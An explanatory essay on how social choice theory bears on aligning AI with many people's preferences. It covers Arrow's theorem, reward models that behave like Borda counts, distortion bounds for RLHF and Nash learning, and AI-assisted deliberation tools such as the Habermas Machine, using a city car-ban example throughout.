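Suppose the city has three equal groups. People who live in the centre want cars banned. Commuters need to drive but would pay a charge for emptier roads. Shopkeepers want no change, but would prefer a ban that exempts deliveries to a charge on every van.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central residents | Ban | Charge | No change |
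| Commuters | Charge | No change | Ban |
| Shopkeepers | No change | Ban | Charge |

Two-thirds of residents prefer the ban to the charge, two-thirds prefer the charge to no change, and two-thirds prefer no change to the ban. Whichever plan the council adopts, two-thirds of residents would prefer a specific alternative. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. The majority's preferences are circular even though each resident's ranking is consistent. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on which pair it votes on first. Starting with the ban against the charge leads to no change, while starting with the charge against no change leads to the ban.

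The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, lists the four conditions that no rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy together:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule produces a ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone prefers the ban to the charge, so does the collective ranking.
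- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of the ban and the charge depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third plan.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single person's ranking always becomes the collective one.

Majority voting between pairs meets the last three conditions, but in a cycle it doesn't produce a ranking at all.

A city can avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem in several ways. Majority voting works when there are only two options. It also works when the options lie on a line, such as how much to spend on buses, and each resident likes an amount less the further it is from their ideal. The median resident's ideal then beats or ties with every other amount. A rule can also take account of how strongly people feel, but this requires a way to compare strength of feeling between people. Or the city can drop the independence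 condition and let its ranking of two plans depend on how residents rank a third. The theorem doesn't imply that cycles are common or that all rules are equally bad.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers who fit one reward model to many annotators' choices are using an aggregation rule, even if they didn't mean to choose one. Suppose three annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Every annotator compares every pair, and the developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to the 15 choices.

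| Pair | Choices | Actual share | Share predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 to 2 | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 3 to 2 | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 5 to 0 | 100% | 82% |

Response A beats both B and C by majority vote. But B wins 7 comparisons in total, A wins 6 and C wins 2, and the fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. A language model trained on these scores would learn to give response B, although most annotators prefer A.

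This happens because the best-fitting model predicts as many wins for each response as it had. If all pairs come up equally often, a response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores rank responses by total wins. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival a voter ranks below it, produces the same order. Here B gets one point from each of three annotators and two from each of the others, for a total of 7.

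Nobody prefers C to B, yet B wins only because C is included. If the developer had left C out, A would have won by 3 to 2. This violates independence, and it gives whoever selects the responses some power over the result. Annotators also have some power. If the three who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, and A would win.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result for "hidden context", their term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. When hidden context varies, a reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs still ranks responses by Borda count.

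Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility (a number for how good a response is for someone) when the chatbot mentions the grants, and 20% gain 10. Mentioning them is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving them out, so the chatbot learns to do that. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4 and leaving the grants out would be better. The comparisons would be identical in both cases if people always chose what was best for them. The researchers prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons of this kind aren't enough to identify the response with the highest average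 utility.

They also note that the order is normally correct if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Ignoring strong feelings is also sometimes wise, because a system that gave them full weight could serve whoever has the most extreme preferences.

A developer can at least look for hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one score. The training data combined judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the models' input did not include labels showing which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the low end of its predicted range cut this to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy at judging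 helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This cautious scoring is a different aggregation rule, which gives more weight to a minority's strong objection.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

Defenders of the estimation view can answer that the target is simply average utility, and that Borda is a rough way to reach it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how rough. They define

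distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

and look for its value in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that users could have been twice as well off on average. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses between two responses by a Bradley-Terry formula of their own, with a number β for how reliably they choose the one they like better.

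If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with infinitely many people. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of this number, provided that the developer lets the model move as far as it likes from its original behaviour. The true worst case lies somewhere between the two columns on the right, and for large β it is at least about β.

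| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees are better when people choose less reliably. Someone who always picks their favourite reveals only a ranking. If they instead pick it 60% of the time when they slightly prefer it and 73% of the time when they strongly prefer it, many choices also reveal how strong the preference is.

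Some loss is unavoidable, as an example with β = 5 shows. A fifth of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, but the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. Every response therefore wins about half of its comparisons with each of the others, so A can't be identified from the win rates. A's average utility is 0.20 and that of each other response is 0.08. A rule that uses these win rates to pick from a long list will almost always pick a response with an average utility of 0.08, a distortion of about 2.5.

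Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats in a head-to-head comparison. With the five annotators above, it would always give A, and with three groups in a perfect cycle, it would give each option a third of the time. In practice, developers also keep a trained model close to its original behaviour. Under this constraint, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β, and it can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee in all these cases.

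These are worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning gives better results on ordinary data. They also depend on the assumptions that one person's 0.5 equals another's and that the average is what matters, and critics of the estimation view dispute both.

Some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same answer. If half of users value only response A and half value only B, any single policy has an average utility of 0.5, while a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can reach 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got about 93% of the utility it could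 have had instead of 78%. Tailoring answers to groups can help with choices like coffee or the tone of a chatbot's replies, but not with decisions that must be the same for everyone, such as whether a city closes its centre to cars.

### Two populations that look the same in pairs

Comparing options two at a time can also hide what kind of disagreement a group has. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations that rank three options. In the version below, each population has 600 people.

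| Ranking | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100 | 300 |
| A, C, B | 100 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 100 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 100 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 300 |

In both populations, every pair splits 300 to 300, so a reward model would give all three options equal scores. But the first population looks just like 600 people ranking at random, and 200 of them rank B last. The second consists of two opposed camps, and everybody in it ranks B second, which makes B an obvious compromise.

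Asking people for their favourite of all three separates the two populations, because each option gets 200 votes in the first, while in the second A and C get 300 each and B gets none. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that two common measures of how divisive an option is need exactly this kind of information about sets of three. Sets of three aren't always enough either, because for any set size, some populations look identical in all sets up to that size but differ in sets one larger. But if preferences lie on a line or follow a standard statistical model of rankings, pairs contain all the information.

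The limit applies to totals over the whole population. A developer who collects several choices from each annotator and records who made them can see whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C. Gölz and colleagues note that such patterns might also help find the best response, though the rules they studied don't use them. Keeping annotators' identities attached to their choices is therefore an easy precaution.

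### Deciding from a sample of people and issues

So far everyone has ranked every option. In a real consultation, the council has each person's votes on only a few issues. Qiu asks whether Arrow's problem changes when a rule has only such a sample. In his model, each observation is the opinion of a randomly chosen person on a randomly chosen issue, with more important issues coming up more often. The council then chooses from the available policies, where a policy is a position on every issue.

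For yes-or-no issues the news is good. With enough votes, the agreement between a policy and the sample is close to its agreement with the whole population, for all available policies at once. The number of votes that guarantees this is

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where ε is the error the council will tolerate, δ is the probability of exceeding it and c is a constant. V, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the available policies are. It is the largest number of issues on which they include every combination of yes and no. If the council can decide 500 statements separately, V is 500. If it has to adopt one of eight party manifestos, V is at most 3, because three issues already have eight combinations, and far fewer votes will do. Halving the error takes a little over four times as many votes.

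The policy that agrees most with the sample is then within 2ε of the best available one. This bound is an average over issues, so the policy can still be wrong on the car ban. The bound also requires random sampling, which Polis's selection of statements doesn't provide. Somebody also has to decide how important each issue is.

With three or more options per issue, rules that add up points, such as Borda's, also generalise from a sample when the number of issues is finite. But Arrow's conflict remains. Qiu proves that no rule based on such samples can satisfy probabilistic versions of Pareto efficiency and independence together with a condition on convergence. When issues constrain one another, he traces the impossibility to a particular kind of cycle among the available policies. A larger sample makes the council more certain of what its chosen rule would decide for the whole population,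 but doesn't make the rule easier to choose.

### Representing several views at once

One response is to stop looking for a single winner. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to summarise a population's opinions in a short list of statements, including statements that no participant wrote. They rely on two kinds of query. A discriminative query asks how well a given statement captures a given person's view. A generative query asks for a new statement that would suit as large a part of a group as the organiser specifies. With 100 people and five statements, the process described by Fish and colleagues works like this:

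1. The language model writes a statement for the people who don't yet have one. It aims to make the least satisfied member of some group of 20 as satisfied as possible.
2. It predicts how well the statement captures each person's view, and the process assigns the statement to the 20 people it suits best.
3. Those 20 drop out, and the process repeats until it has five statements.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the list has a property called balanced justified representation. If 20 or more people would all rate any possible statement at least 6 out of 7, at least one of them is given a statement they rate 6 or higher. The same holds for every other rating, so the summary can't completely leave out a fifth of the people if they share a view. CoVal's core criteria, which keep only highly rated and compatible ideas, don't have this guarantee.

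In a trial on abortion policy, researchers produced five statements from the opinions of 100 Americans and showed them to 100 others. They matched each statement to a fifth of the second group, and 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one chose a rating below "well". This is encouraging for such a divisive subject, particularly because the raters had not supplied the original opinions.

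The original guarantee doesn't allow for the mistakes that real language models make. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, prove a version that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. Their process also divides a fixed number of words between views. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, a list with one sentence for each opinion would represent everybody but make the group look evenly split. Their rule gives the majority nine-tenths of the words.

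A list of five statements describes public opinion well, but the council still has to decide whether to ban cars. Its members could read the list and then apply some other rule, or look for wording that most people accept.

### Searching for common ground

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built in 2024, searched for such wording. Members of a small group wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the Schulze method to combine the predicted rankings. If one option beats every other head-to-head, this voting rule picks it, so it would pick A for the five annotators above. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

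Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report that the 5,734 participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. The preference was modest, at a little over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, write that the simulated election contributed most to people's support for the statements. They present the voting rule as something an organiser could change, for instance to give minorities more weight. An earlier version of the system was tried with several rules, from averaging everyone's predicted satisfaction to considering only the least satisfied person. The rule didn't fully control the outcome, though, since the first statements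 reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. Critics quoted in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* object that building a system to maximise agreement already decides what deliberation is for.

How people are divided into groups can matter as much as the formula for combining their preferences. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes a 2024 Israeli and Palestinian dialogue. The organisers expected unequal numbers from each side and didn't want to turn anyone away, so they used measures that give every side equal influence. They also treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third side, because dividing people only into Israelis and Palestinians could have marginalised them. In a measure that averages over sides, this gives Israeli Jews a third of the weight instead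 of half, and no survey could have shown which weight was correct.

The organisers first held separate dialogues with each side, partly to build trust. About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue and voted on five demands to world leaders. The organisers calculated the results in three ways. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the demand with the fewest first-place votes. The Dowdall score gives a demand 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. The last column shows what share of the side that liked each demand least agreed with it.

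| Demand | Instant-runoff place | Dowdall score | Lowest agreement on any side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire and release of all hostages | 1 | 0.88 | 92% |
| Recognition of both sides' trauma | 2 | 0.27 | 90% |
| International fund for a lasting solution | 3 | 0.33 | 93% |
| Civil society's inclusion in peace talks | 4 | 0.29 | 94% |
| Coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 5 | 0.31 | 93% |

The demand to recognise trauma comes second by one method and last by the other two. The demand to include civil society has the broadest agreement but comes fourth in both rankings. The gaps in the last column are tiny and could be due to one or two people. The ceasefire comes first in both rankings, and every demand had at least 90% agreement on every side, so the participants could sign a joint letter without deciding which method was best.

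All the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, and the organisers warn against reading the results as the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general. They also note that looking for agreement favours vague statements. Among five messages to people in the region, the one that demanded an end to occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest agreement, at 84%.

### Asking people which rule to use

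Organisers could also treat the rule as something people have preferences about. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, consider rules that combine the harm to each group into one number:

total harm = (sum over groups of share × harm^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is average harm, and as p grows it approaches the harm to the worst-off group. A few choices can reveal someone's p. Suppose one plan does 4 points of harm to each half of the city, while another does none to one half and 7 to the other. The even plan scores 4 for every p. The uneven plan scores 3.5 at p = 1 and 4.9 at p = 2, and the two plans tie at about p = 1.24. Someone who chooses the even plan therefore has a p above about 1.24, and the next question can narrow the range further. The method needed about ten questions on average and never more than 25.

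Becquey and colleagues tested the method only on language models from 2024 and 2025, and the results give reason for caution because they depended on where the questions started. The models' answers implied that average harm matters most when the questions started from p = 1, but seemed to give more weight to the worst-off when the questions started from the other extreme. People might be more consistent, but they also reverse their preferences between bets depending on how researchers ask.

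Even if residents gave steady answers, they might disagree about p. The council would then need another rule to combine their views on p, and it couldn't get that rule from the same survey. Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. For example, a resident with a p of 1.5 and another with a p of 10 both choose the even plan.

### What data can settle

The council can use data to check whether the disagreement matters for the car ban. Full rankings from a random sample would show whether the ban, the charge and no change form a cycle, and whether majority voting, Borda and instant runoff produce the same winner. The council could also drop the least popular plan and see if the winner changes. If one plan wins every time, the estimation view is good enough for this decision, and the remaining uncertainty is sampling error, which a larger sample reduces.

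When the rules produce different winners, the council has to decide what it owes to whom, including whether commuters from outside the city get a vote, whether a shopkeeper who might lose her business counts for more than a driver who would lose five minutes, and whether each district should have equal weight. The council can learn from surveys what residents think about these questions, and from experiments which procedures people accept after losing, but it still has to make the choice itself. It should choose before it sees the rankings, because anyone who knows the winner under each rule can pick the rule that produces the winner they want.
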